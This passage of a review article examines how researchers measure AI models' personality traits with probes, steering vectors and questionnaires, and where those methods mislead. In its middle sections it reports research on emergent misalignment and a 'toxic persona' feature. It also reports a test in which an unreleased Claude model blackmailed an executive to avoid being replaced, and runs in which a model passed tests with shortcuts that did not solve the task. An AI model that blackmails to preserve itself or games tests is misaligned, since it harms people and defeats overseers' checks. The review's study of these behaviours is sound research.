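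Hsu and colleagues also asked whether the models' predictions about people follow the human pattern. They gave each model a student's answers to one questionnaire and had it predict that student's answers to the others. Larger models reproduced the pattern of human correlations better, but also exaggerated it. The researchers measured the exaggeration by the slope of the model's correlations against the human ones. For example, if two human correlations are .2 and .4 and the model's are .3 and .6, the slope is 1.5. The actual slope was 1.53 for the instruction-tuned Qwen 14B and 0.52 for the smallest Qwen model.

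Part of the exaggeration may arise because people answer carelessly or inconsistently, which weakens the correlations between real questionnaires. After the researchers corrected for this across the seven questionnaires, the slopes of the larger models were still between 1.19 and 1.39. Across the 16 subscales, the same correction lowered the slopes to between 0.62 and 0.92. The researchers trust this second result less because the Big Five subscales have only two items each, which makes their reliability hard to estimate.

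Models whose maps matched the human one better also had steeper slopes (r = .68 across the 14 versions). But the base version of Qwen 14B had a slope of 1.28 although its directions hardly matched the human matrix. Evidently a model can predict how people's traits go together even if its directions, at least as this method extracts them, aren't arranged in the human pattern.

### How probes exaggerate the map

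The researchers next looked for the exaggeration inside the models. They trained ridge probes to predict each student's real answer from a model's hidden state just before the model made its own prediction, and calculated a slope from the correlations between the probes' predictions. In nine models, these slopes ranged from 1.38 to 1.77, while the slopes of the models' own predictions ranged from 0.52 to 1.53. For the smallest Qwen model, the figures were 1.47 and 0.52. This difference might seem to show that even a tiny model represents an exaggerated version of human personality and loses most of it on the way to the output.

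To test this, Hsu and colleagues generated artificial data with exactly the human correlations, turned them into long vectors by a random projection and added noise. A perfect instrument would recover a slope of 1. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, the probes gave these slopes instead:

| Strength of the signal relative to the noise | Slope |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.54 |
| 0.3 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 1.08 |
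| 10 | 1.04 |

So a probe can exaggerate correlations merely because its input is noisy. A small example shows how. Suppose calmness and patience correlate at .5 in people, and a hidden state contains a noisy reading of each, c and p, with as much noise as signal. Because the traits are related, a probe can improve its prediction of one by also using the reading of the other. The weights with the smallest squared error are

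predicted calmness = 0.47c + 0.13p

predicted patience = 0.13c + 0.47p

The two noisy readings correlate at .25, but the predictions correlate at .69, above the true .5, because both predictions use the same two readings. With less noise, the probe would rely less on the reading of the other trait, and the correlation between the predictions would approach .5.

The researchers estimated how much of each model's slope this effect explains. They estimated that noise alone would produce slopes between 1.11 and 1.48, which leaves an excess of between −0.09 and 0.66. The instruction-tuned Qwen 3B had no excess, and the instruction-tuned Qwen 14B had the largest. These corrections are rough because the noise estimates come from the trait directions, not the probes.

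The artificial data also showed that noise barely affects the pattern of the correlations, so it should distort the probes' Mantel correlations less than their slopes. The Mantel correlations ranged from .73 to .84, even in base models and in the smallest Qwen model. But the prompt contains the student's answers to one questionnaire, and the probe is trained on real answers to another, so it can learn how the two are related in people as long as the hidden state preserves some of the answers in the prompt. The hidden states clearly preserve information about individual students, since pairing them with the wrong students reduced the slope for Llama 8B from 1.70 to 0.25. A useful comparison would be a probe trained directly on the answers in the prompt. If its correlations matched the human ones as closely, the model would not be needed to explain the match.

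### Two values for the same model

Both studies tested the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, but Geng and colleagues found a Mantel correlation of .77 and Hsu and colleagues one of .42, or .29 with the layer fixed in advance. The studies differ in almost every step:

| | Geng and colleagues | Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | 385 scales | 16 subscales |
| Human data | Ratings of fictional characters by others | Students' ratings of themselves |
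| How the prompt conveys the trait | Names the trait and a character | Sets some questionnaire answers to the extreme and the rest at random |
| Answers from the model | Only those that clearly show the trait | All |
| Language of the prompts | English | Traditional Chinese |

The prompts probably matter a great deal. "You are Petyr Baelish, known for being cunning" leaves no doubt about what to portray, while a prompt for high extraversion in the other study contains two relevant answers among 112 random ones. Reverse items may have weakened the signal further. One of the questionnaire's two items for each Big Five trait is a reverse item, but the researchers describe setting all items of a subscale to the maximum and don't mention reversing any at this step. Without a correction, the "extravert" would claim to be both outgoing and reserved.

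Differences in the human data also help explain the higher figure. Fictional characters are often consistently good or bad, and averaging over many raters removes most of the noise, so the correlations between traits can be very strong. Real students are more mixed, and each student's answers contain errors that are not averaged out. Impressions of characters are also closer to a language model's training text, much of which describes people from the outside. The model may represent which traits people attribute together more accurately than which traits occur together in a student.

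Using characters from the human ratings explains at most part of the gap, because the figure for trait words alone was still .64. How much each difference contributes will remain unknown until someone applies one study's prompts to the other's traits. Neither number is a definitive measure of the similarity between Qwen's map and the human one.

### When the theory's groups don't appear

Researchers have also compared the internal geometry of models with Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory which holds that moral judgment rests on several distinct concerns. The theory sorts these into an individualizing group (care, fairness and liberty), which protects individuals, and a binding group (loyalty, authority and sanctity), which holds communities together.

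In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe for each of the six moral foundations on three base models from the OLMo family. Each probe learned to distinguish 32 sentences about a violation, such as a betrayal, from 32 neutral sentences on matching topics, and its weights gave the direction for that foundation. In the smallest model, the six directions had an average cosine similarity of about .26, compared with .01 for the directions of six unrelated concepts such as tense and sentiment. The moral directions therefore have something in common, but it could be emotional charge rather than morality.

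The directions did not form the two groups that the theory predicts. The most consistent pair was care and sanctity, which belong to different groups but both concern protecting something vulnerable. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect result would have a p-value of .10. The p-values in the smallest model were between .40 and .80. Reblitz-Richardson therefore reports no evidence for the two groups but does not conclude that they are absent.

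*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found a different arrangement in 14 models from other families. The study measured how well directions separated Reddit posts that people had labelled with one of five foundations. Loyalty and authority were close together in every model, as the theory predicts. But fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, and sanctity was usually separate from the other four. The two studies built their directions and measured distances differently, so their disagreement about care and sanctity may not reflect a difference between the models.

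It may not be a difference between models and people either. Yu and colleagues point out that the two groups don't appear consistently in human data from different cultures. Both studies tested for the groups by comparing models with a theory's summary of human morality, not with a matrix of human judgments. If the summary is wrong for many people, a model that doesn't fit it could still have a humanlike map.

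### Having a map and using it

A match between the two maps supports the claim that a model has organised trait concepts, but it doesn't show where the model itself falls on those traits. Reversing every trait would leave the similarities unchanged, as it would for the circle of values that SQuID recovered, so a cruel model and a kind one could have identical similarity matrices. Researchers would have to project the model's own ordinary answers onto the trait directions to find where it falls, and they would still have the difficulties of finding a zero and a unit.

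A matching map also does not show that the model uses it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* describes networks, much simpler than language models, that were trained to compute two properties of their input, some simple and some complex. Two networks that both computed complex properties looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple ones, because the simple properties dominated the hidden states. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows mathematically that such networks can compute the same function with different similarity matrices, unless something forces them towards a single solution. Two systems may therefore do different things even if their maps match well, or similar things even if their maps match poorly, as the base models' maps do with the human one.

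Steering tests more directly whether a model uses its map. If it does, pushing its hidden states towards loneliness should also lower its answers about life satisfaction, by roughly as much as the map implies. Hsu and colleagues tried this in Llama 8B. When they steered with directions from probes for all 16 subscales, the pattern of changes had a Mantel correlation of .28 with the human matrix (p = .009). They also steered with the directions that had formed the map, which came from contrasting answers, but only nine subscales had reliable enough directions. The correlation for those nine was .14 and could be due to chance (p = .22). The researchers call these experiments exploratory.

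Yu and colleagues had clearer results for morality. Steering with a foundation's direction changed a model's answers to a moral questionnaire steadily and as expected in 68 of 70 cases. It also shifted answers about politics and personal values, so the directions affect more than the concepts they were built from. The binding foundations moved models towards conservatism, as they do in people. But these were all ratings of questionnaire items, and a model that rates loyalty as more important may not act more loyally.

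## Whether internal readings predict behaviour

A trait direction can be related to behaviour in several ways. A reading taken before the model answers might predict the answer, and a change in the reading during training might predict how the trained model will behave. Adding the direction to the hidden states might also change what the model does. Researchers have to test these separately, because one can hold without the others. For example, a reading might predict the model's answers even if adding the direction doesn't change them.

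### Prompts that ask for the trait

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues tested readings taken before the model answers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) cites their paper for the finding that hidden states at the last token of the prompt can predict how strongly the prompt brings out a trait. A developer could in principle use such a reading to stop a cruel answer before the model starts writing it.

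But if some prompts openly ask for the trait, they can produce a strong correlation by themselves. In this invented example, a model answers two questions under each of three instructions, and a judge rates the cruelty of the answers from 0 to 100:

| Instruction | Reading before answer 1 | Rating of answer 1 | Reading before answer 2 | Rating of answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Be kind" | 1 | 12 | 2 | 8 |
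| None | 4 | 22 | 5 | 18 |
| "Be cruel" | 8 | 82 | 9 | 78 |

Over all six answers, the readings and ratings correlate at .93. Yet under every instruction, the higher reading comes before the kinder answer. The reading detects only the instruction, which is already visible in the prompt. To show that a reading adds information, researchers have to report how well it predicts differences between answers given under the same instruction, or show that it predicts behaviour better than the prompt text does.

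*Neural Transparency*, the November 2025 attempt to predict a chatbot's traits from its system prompt, shows how much of a reading can come from the request. The researchers had Claude Haiku write 25 system prompts for each of eight traits, five at each level from 1 to 5, and ran the prompts through Llama 3.2 3B. They then measured how much of the variation in the internal scores the requested level explained (R²):

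| Trait | R² |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | .73 to .90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | .56 to .57 |
| Hallucination | .34 |

These figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the layer that gave the best average result on the same prompts. More importantly, the researchers compared the score with what the prompt requested, not with what the chatbot later did. The weak result for hallucination matters most, because people seldom ask a chatbot to make things up, so a warning would be especially useful. The researchers suggest that hallucination is hard to elicit consistently, and that refusals may have left them with fewer good examples of undesirable traits.

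Eighty people each designed a chatbot for emotional support and predicted its traits. Their predictions differed from the internal scores on 11 of 15 traits, which the researchers take as evidence that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave. But the internal scores could just as well be wrong. Shorter prompts, for example, got more extreme scores than longer prompts with equivalent content.

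### When a trained behaviour returns

Kwon and colleagues compared an internal reading with a prediction from the text. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Developers can reduce this with "inoculation prompting", where they put an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and leave it out after training. The model learns to misbehave mainly when it sees the instruction.

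The behaviour can return under other prompts, including seemingly harmless ones such as "You write secure code", as earlier researchers had found. To find out which prompts bring it back, Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen 2.5 models on five harmful datasets, then tried a range of system prompts. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the original instruction.

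For each prompt, they recorded the hidden state just before the answer and calculated its cosine similarity to the average hidden state of the training examples. They used different questions to measure the hidden states and the behaviour. In a second experiment, they trained models to write in capital letters and used the same method to predict when the capitals would return. These are the rank correlations between each kind of similarity and how often the behaviour returned:

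| Behaviour | Model | Similarity of hidden states | Similarity of text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Qwen 2.5 7B | .89 | .67 |
| Misalignment | Qwen 2.5 14B | .77 | .51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen 2.5 7B | .90 | −.24 |
| Capital letters | Qwen 2.5 14B | .92 | −.19 |

The results for misalignment are more informative than those for capitalization. In the capitalization experiment, some prompts told the model not to use capitals. An embedding model probably places these close to "You always capitalize your responses", because both are about capitals, so the text embeddings were a weak baseline. The best layer for predicting capitals was also very close to the output, at layer 27 of 28 in the smaller model and 47 of 48 in the larger one. A hidden state there may just contain the capital letter that the model is about to write. For misalignment, the best layers were 16 and 32.

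Some of the prompts directly asked for bad advice, so even misalignment was partly easy to predict. A harder comparison would use hidden states from the same model before fine-tuning. If those predicted the behaviour equally well, the reading would depend little on what the model learned in fine-tuning. Kwon and colleagues also point out that their results are correlational and don't show that the similarity causes the behaviour to return.

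### Changes during training

Readings might also reveal that training has changed a model's character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) credits *Persona Vectors* with showing that trait directions predict and control the personality changes from narrow fine-tuning. It suggests that training on insecure code pushes a model along an existing "evil" direction because this is more efficient than learning only to write insecure code.

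In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such a direction without choosing the trait in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as the sum of a few directions, called features, from a list of 2.1 million. They ran 44 questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice or insecure code, and picked 1,000 features whose activity had risen. Then they steered with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. One of these, the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined.

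The rise in this feature's activity separated misaligned models from aligned ones, even when the researchers measured it on a single question. Some of this success was expected, because they had selected features that rose in misaligned models. Better evidence is that the feature sometimes revealed a harmful training procedure before the researchers' usual evaluation, which samples and grades answers, found any misalignment.

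A single feature is still a small part of what training changes. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examines the features whose activity changed most in four fine-tuned models. Most had no obvious connection with alignment and concerned matters such as the structure of a conversation. Features for refusal, crisis response and empathetic language became less active. A misaligned model may therefore have lost some restraint as well as gained a villainous persona, and a monitor that tracks only an "evil" direction could miss that loss.

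Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried to forecast misalignment from the very first step of training. The outcome was a margin, the log probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer to the same question:

margin = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

Nadaf calculated how the first update to Qwen 2.5 14B would change the margin for each group of similar questions, then trained the model and measured the actual change. The predicted and actual changes correlated at .77 to .80, and the forecast held for up to 375 training steps.

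This forecast is of little use for identifying dangerous training data. It mostly identified questions on which the margin moves easily, and the margin also rose when the insecure code was presented as educational, a framing that usually causes much less misalignment. In free answers, the models trained on ordinary insecure code were misaligned 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version, the opposite of the expected order.

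A margin can also change substantially without changing what the model writes. Suppose the log probabilities are −40 for the misaligned answer and −30 for the aligned one, so the margin is −10. If training changes them to −36 and −31, the margin rises to −5, but the aligned answer is still e⁵, or about 150, times as likely. A shift in probability may be an early sign of misconduct, but it may also never grow large enough to produce any.

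### Sounding generous and giving money

A judge's rating of an answer is not always a good measure of conduct either. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (March 2026), Sun and Zhang had Qwen 2.5 7B play games that required a decision, usually about money. They compared the decision with GPT-4.1-mini's rating of how altruistic the answer was and with the answer's projection on an altruism direction.

The model first received five instructions that encouraged altruism, five that encouraged selfishness, or none. In each game, the altruistic instructions raised both the ratings and the projections. Both were about as low with selfish instructions as with none. The model may be selfish by default in these games, or the direction may detect altruism without distinguishing selfishness from ordinary behaviour. The projections came from the finished answers, so they could not have served as a warning.

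The researchers then steered the model with the altruism direction and with one for forgiveness:

| Direction | Decision | Judge's rating | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | How much of $100 to give to another player | Rose | Gave up to $55 on average instead of $15 |
| Altruism | How much to pay a player it had caused to lose $100 | Tripled | Paid about 50% more |
| Forgiveness | How much to entrust to a player who had returned nothing before | Rose | Became less forgiving |

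The first result is good evidence that steering can change decisions as well as words, though no real money was at stake. The last result shows how a judge can be misled. Under strong steering, the model talked about rebuilding confidence and sent only around $30 as a careful first step. Without steering, it tended to sympathise with the other player and consider what it might gain by investing. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rated the cautious answers as highly forgiving. It had also selected the examples that defined the direction, so the direction and the ratings could both reflect the same mistaken idea of forgiveness.

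Steering away from altruism worked less well. Moderate steering made the model slightly more selfish, but stronger steering increased its offers in two games, so altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction. At extreme strengths the model also became less coherent, and its decisions sometimes contradicted its stated reasons.

Sun and Zhang built separate directions for whether the model expects other players to be altruistic or forgiving. Steering with these directions changed its predictions about other players more than steering with the original ones did. So the model's representations of its own generosity and of other people's seem partly separate. A direction built from texts about generosity in general might miss this distinction.

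### Emotion vectors and misconduct

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026) reports steering experiments on more serious misconduct. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories in which characters experienced each of 171 emotions, such as "afraid" and "brooding". They then ran the stories back through the model and extracted a characteristic pattern of activity for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

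One experiment tested whether the vectors detect more than emotional words by using prompts that differed only in a number. In one set, a user reported taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asked for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's answer and the "calm" vector became less active. Only the number changed, so the difference in activity must reflect what the dose implied.

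The researchers then gave the model pairs of activities and recorded which it preferred. The 64 activities ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The more an activity activated the vectors of pleasant emotions, the more the model tended to prefer it. Steering with a pleasant emotion while the model read an option also made it prefer that option more. This suggests that the vectors influence the model's preferences. The correlation alone could not show this, because the model could simply have learned to choose the activities people find pleasant.

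In another test, an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering with the "desperate" vector increased this rate, and steering with "calm" reduced it. (The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.)

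Emotions other than desperation also affected blackmail, but less predictably. Moderate steering with "anger" increased it, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because it removed the model's hesitation.

The researchers found a similar pattern in programming tasks that had no honest solution. In one, the model had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem, and fell once the shortcut worked. Across a set of such tasks, steering with the "desperate" vector increased cheating, while steering with the "calm" vector reduced it.

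When the researchers reduced "calm", the model's text contained outbursts in capital letters. Increasing "desperate" raised its rate of cheating just as much, but its reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical, so a judge looking for signs of desperation in the text would have missed it. Sun and Zhang found the opposite mismatch, in which the model's words were forgiving but its decisions were not. Neither words nor steering can therefore replace a record of what the model does.

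Two other studies help show how general emotion steering is. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering worked in the expected direction in all nine models tested. However, the published effects are changes in the activation of the target emotion, and they ranged from about 17 in one model to 7,591 in another, mostly because the geometry of the models' hidden states differs. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found that vectors extracted from images selectively changed which emotions a model predicted, while random vectors of the same length did not. Predicting emotions is still very different from behaviour such as blackmail.

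### A passing state and a lasting trait

An internal reading can reflect a passing state rather than a lasting trait. Anthropic describes its emotion vectors as mainly "local", meaning that they represent the emotion most relevant to what the model is writing or about to write. When Claude writes a story, the vectors temporarily represent the character's emotions. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector responded first to the executive, who was begging a colleague to keep quiet, and later to the model's own situation. Its activation returned to normal after the blackmail.

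A trait depends on how readily such a state arises as well as on what the model does in it. Suppose two models cheat in 40% of programming tasks when they are in a "desperate" state and in 5% otherwise. Model A enters the state in 5% of tasks and model B in 50%. Their overall rates of cheating are

A: 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 5% = 6.75%

B: 0.50 × 40% + 0.50 × 5% = 22.5%

Model B is over three times as likely to cheat, but researchers who steered both models into the state would find the same effect in each. A single reading at a tense moment could also be identical in both. To measure the trait, researchers would have to record how often each model enters the state over many ordinary tasks.

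Anthropic compared the model before and after the training that made it an assistant. The training increased activation of "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" and decreased activation of intense emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". A change in typical activation is better evidence of a lasting difference than one spike, but it still has to be shown to predict behaviour. A single reading of character may also not reflect a lasting trait, because a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends strongly on the user's latest message.

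### Why successful steering is not enough

Steering can change behaviour through a route that the model rarely uses. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusals as an example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. A hidden state may predict refusals only because an earlier process causes both. If changing the state changes how often the model refuses, then the state affects refusals under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that researchers have found the mechanism behind ordinary refusals, or that the intervention will work on new kinds of prompts.

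Changing a number in a model's hidden state can steer its behaviour even when reading that number is nearly useless for predicting behaviour. Suppose the cruelty of an answer equals 3a + b, where a and b are two numbers in the hidden state. Adding 1 to a makes the answer 3 points crueller. But in ordinary conversations a stays between −0.01 and 0.01 while b varies from −1 to 1, so a accounts for almost none of the difference between a cruel answer and a kind one.

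Many different vectors can also have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* derives this from a linear approximation. If v is the vector that researchers add, α is the steering strength and J describes how the output responds to small changes in the hidden state, then

change in output ≈ αJv

Adding any vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0 to the steering vector v does not change the result. For instance, if the output depends only on the first of three numbers, steering with (1, 0, 0) and with (1, 0, 5) has the same effect, although their cosine similarity is about .20. But a text at (0, 0, 4) has a projection of 0 on the first vector and 3.9 on the second. A direction that steers perfectly can therefore give high readings for something that has no influence on the output.

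The study's experiments support this less firmly than the mathematics does. In two models, adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to a trait direction made little difference, but the addition would be a small change if the original direction was much longer than 1. In one comparison of two extraction methods, the directions had a cosine similarity of −.54, so they pointed in largely opposite ways, but the texts steered with them got similar sentiment scores. This would also happen if neither direction had much effect.

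The size of a steering effect is also a poor measure of disposition. Zeng and colleagues steered two models as strongly as they could towards the nine traits for agents, which the models show by default, and the ratings rose by an average of only 3.8 points out of 100 in one model and 2.4 in the other. For more general traits, the averages were 21.4 and 11.3, and the largest gains were for hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy, which the models seldom showed by default. Part of the reason is that a trait already rated near 100 can rise only slightly. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a similar mismatch during training. Early versions of a model often failed to express a trait when asked, but directions taken from them could steer as strongly as directions from later versions.

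Removing the ordinary variation along a direction tests more directly whether a model uses it. In the example with 3a + b, holding a at its average would change almost nothing, while holding b at its average would make all ordinary answers about equally cruel. Nadaf tried something similar during fine-tuning, with a small set of directions extracted from Qwen before any harmful training. To obtain them, Nadaf had the model process the same answers after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. The answers' shared wording could not explain the difference in hidden states.

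Removing these directions from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is stronger evidence than steering alone, but the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, which may be why it prevented misalignment.

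A model may rely on a direction in ordinary use and still behave the same after an attempt to remove it, so unchanged behaviour is not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't use the direction. Nadaf edited the weights of already misaligned models in three ways, and the misalignment survived each time. In one case, about 97% of the internal pattern had formed again in the space the edit was supposed to clear.

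## Comparing internal readings with what the model says about itself

If a probe and a questionnaire both give a model a high score for calmness, the model may really be calm, or both methods may be measuring only its calm way of talking. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to tell such cases apart. Researchers measure at least two traits with at least two methods and correlate every measure with every other.

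### A table of traits and methods

This invented matrix shows correlations across many models for two traits, cruelty and curtness, and three methods. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities:

| | Self-report: cruelty | Self-report: curtness | Behaviour: cruelty | Behaviour: curtness | Internal: cruelty | Internal: curtness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report: cruelty | (.90) | | | | | |
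| Self-report: curtness | .50 | (.90) | | | | |
| Behaviour: cruelty | .10 | .05 | (.80) | | | |
| Behaviour: curtness | .05 | .15 | .20 | (.80) | | |
| Internal: cruelty | .60 | .45 | .10 | .05 | (.95) | |
| Internal: curtness | .40 | .55 | .05 | .15 | .65 | (.95) |

Self-reports and internal readings of the same trait correlate fairly well with each other, at .60 for cruelty and .55 for curtness. But neither correlates with behaviour above .15, so whatever they both measure has little to do with how the models act. A researcher who used only these two methods would probably conclude that both work.

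Campbell and Fiske also required two measures of the same trait to correlate more strongly than measures of different traits do, even when those measures use the same method. The internal readings fail this test because the readings for cruelty and curtness correlate at .65. Something other than the two traits, such as distance from the default assistant, may be raising both readings.

Existing studies fill only parts of such a table. Contreras measured five traits in 25 models by self-report and by behaviour, but took no internal readings. Kwon and colleagues compared internal readings with behaviour, one behaviour at a time. Ma and colleagues came closest to a full table by scoring the Big Five from questionnaires, answers rated by a judge, and hidden states. But they tested only three models, too few for correlations across models, and the same judge rated the answers and set the anchors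 for PVNI.

### The same push during a questionnaire and a game

Kocielnik and colleagues used steering to compensate for the shortage of models. They added a direction to a model's hidden states while it answered a questionnaire, then added the same direction at the same strength while it played a risk-taking game in a separate session. If a single disposition for risk-taking governs the model's answers and its play, adding the direction should change both.

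The researchers tested four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families) on the card and balloon games described earlier and on two questionnaires. The BFI-44 measures the Big Five personality traits, and they scored how closely the answers fitted the profile of people who take risks. DOSPERT asks directly about willingness to do risky things. In every case, they used the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers.

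The nine ways of building a direction fall into four families:

- Two use instructions for a particular game, either a command to take risks or a statement of intent to follow a "gain-seeking strategy".
- Two use the model's own choices in a game, without any written description of risk.
- Three use descriptions of risk-takers that mention neither game. One of these lists risky acts such as putting much of one's income into a speculative stock, one describes a thrill-seeker, and one follows the persona-vector recipe with the description "risk-seeking and bold".
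- Two use a Big Five profile (open and outgoing, but not conscientious, agreeable or anxious), either as one description or as a sum of five separate directions.

Steering with a random direction can also change a model's answers, so the researchers steered each model with eight random directions for comparison. For each direction, they measured how much the model's answers differed between adding it and subtracting it. A direction passed if this difference lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random directions' average, on the expected side. For example, if the random differences had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a risk direction would need a difference above 0.7.

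These are the median effects, in standard deviations of the random directions:

| Source of the direction | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a game | 6.2 | 6.9 on the BFI-44, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The directions from descriptions and Big Five profiles passed 31 of 40 self-report tests and none of the 40 behavioural tests. Directions from the model's own choices passed all 16 behavioural tests but had weak and inconsistent effects on self-report. Directions from instructions for a game were the only ones that affected both behaviour and self-report, passing 11 of 16 behavioural tests and 24 of 32 self-report tests.

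The descriptions left behaviour unchanged, but the same push changed the questionnaire answers, so a weak push does not explain the result. When the researchers varied the strength from half to eight times that of the main experiment, the descriptions' average effect on behaviour never exceeded 1.3 standard deviations.

### What remains without the wording cues

The directions from the game instructions, which had looked like the best candidates for a general direction of risk-taking, kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour after Kocielnik and colleagues removed cues such as large quantities from them. They then failed the behavioural test at every strength. Directions from the model's own choices depended less on these cues and kept 74% of their effect after the same treatment.

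The directions that changed self-report also had little in common with those that changed behaviour. Each behavioural direction kept 92 to 97% of its effect after the researchers removed everything it shared with the directions from descriptions and profiles. Self-report and behaviour could still depend on some of the same processing in later layers. Removing components from the hidden states throughout the model, and not only from the direction being added, reduced the effect much more, but this may simply have disrupted the model's ability to answer.

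The researchers then combined a direction B that changes behaviour with a direction S that changes self-report:

v = (1 − β)B + sβS

Here β, between 0.3 and 0.7, is the weight of the self-report direction, and s is +1 or −1. They rescaled the result to a standard length before adding it to the hidden states. If B is (1, 0), S is (0, 1) and β is 0.5, then s = +1 gives (0.5, 0.5), which should raise both the risk the model reports and the risk it takes. With s = −1, the result is (0.5, −0.5), which should make the model play more riskily while describing itself as more cautious.

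This worked in most cases. With s = +1, reported and actual risk moved the same way 91% of the time and opposite ways 8.5% of the time. With s = −1, they moved opposite ways 77.4% of the time, and between 69% and 89% of the time in each of the four models. Some of this success came from the selection method, because the researchers had picked directions that strongly affected one output and barely affected the other. But such directions would have been hard to find if one mechanism firmly controlled both outputs.

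Given this result, a direction built from descriptions of adventurous people may measure how a model talks about adventure. If a model's hidden states move along that direction during training, a developer might reasonably expect the model to describe itself as bolder, but would have little reason to expect it to make bolder decisions. Directions built from the model's own choices don't measure a general disposition either, since they hardly transfer from one game to the other. These are steering experiments, though, so the directions built from descriptions might still predict behaviour even if steering along them doesn't change it.

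### Why other traits might differ

Risk-taking may be an unusually difficult trait to measure. Kocielnik and colleagues point out that people's willingness to take risks varies between areas of life, and that a general tendency explains only part of it. For example, someone who climbs mountains may keep all their savings in the bank. Psychologists have also found that people's answers to questions about risk correlate only weakly with how they play games of this kind, so the games may be part of the problem.

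Directions extracted from written material do sometimes change a model's behaviour. Sun and Zhang's altruism direction made Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models in the risk study, give away more money. Anthropic's emotion vectors changed how often a model resorted to blackmail.

A difference in procedure might explain part of the disagreement. Kocielnik and colleagues measured each decision from the probabilities of possible answers, before the model had written anything, while Sun and Zhang's model wrote out its reasons. A direction that directly affects only how a model talks could still affect its decisions if they depend on the reasoning it writes. Researchers could test this by repeating the risk experiments with models that reason in writing before they choose.

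Training can also connect what models do with what they say about themselves. Kocielnik and colleagues cite an earlier finding that fine-tuning on risky choices can lead a model to describe itself as risk-seeking. Their own results cover mid-sized models making single decisions, and results could differ for larger models or longer tasks.

### Testing a direction with a questionnaire

Many studies check a direction by steering a model with it and giving the model a questionnaire. This may establish little, because in the risk study, directions derived from descriptions usually passed that test but always failed the behavioural one. The same doubt applies to the results of Frising and Balcells, whose steering changed which statements a model chose to describe itself but had little visible effect on its open-ended answers, and to the moral questionnaires that Yu and colleagues used.

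PERSONA, the February 2026 study by Feng and colleagues, tested the steered model on its responses to scenarios, although its description of having the model "complete the BFI-44 questionnaire" sounds like self-report. GPT-4o turned each questionnaire item into a scenario, and GPT-4.1-mini rated the model's response from 1 to 5. An item about being talkative, for example, might become a question about what to do at a party full of strangers. Feng and colleagues considered self-report items unsuitable for language models, partly because Han and colleagues had found a gap between models' answers to such items and their behaviour.

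With this test, the ratings rose almost linearly with steering strength, with correlations above .9 for most traits. Dependability was an exception, perhaps because the unsteered model already scored near the top of the scale. Adding the outgoing and compassionate directions together raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate direction from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

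That last result is the most informative because it shows that the researchers could change one trait in the responses without changing the other in the same way. Subtracting the solitary direction from the outgoing one also raised extraversion further, but this is hardly surprising. The two directions are nearly opposite, so subtracting one is much like adding more of the other.

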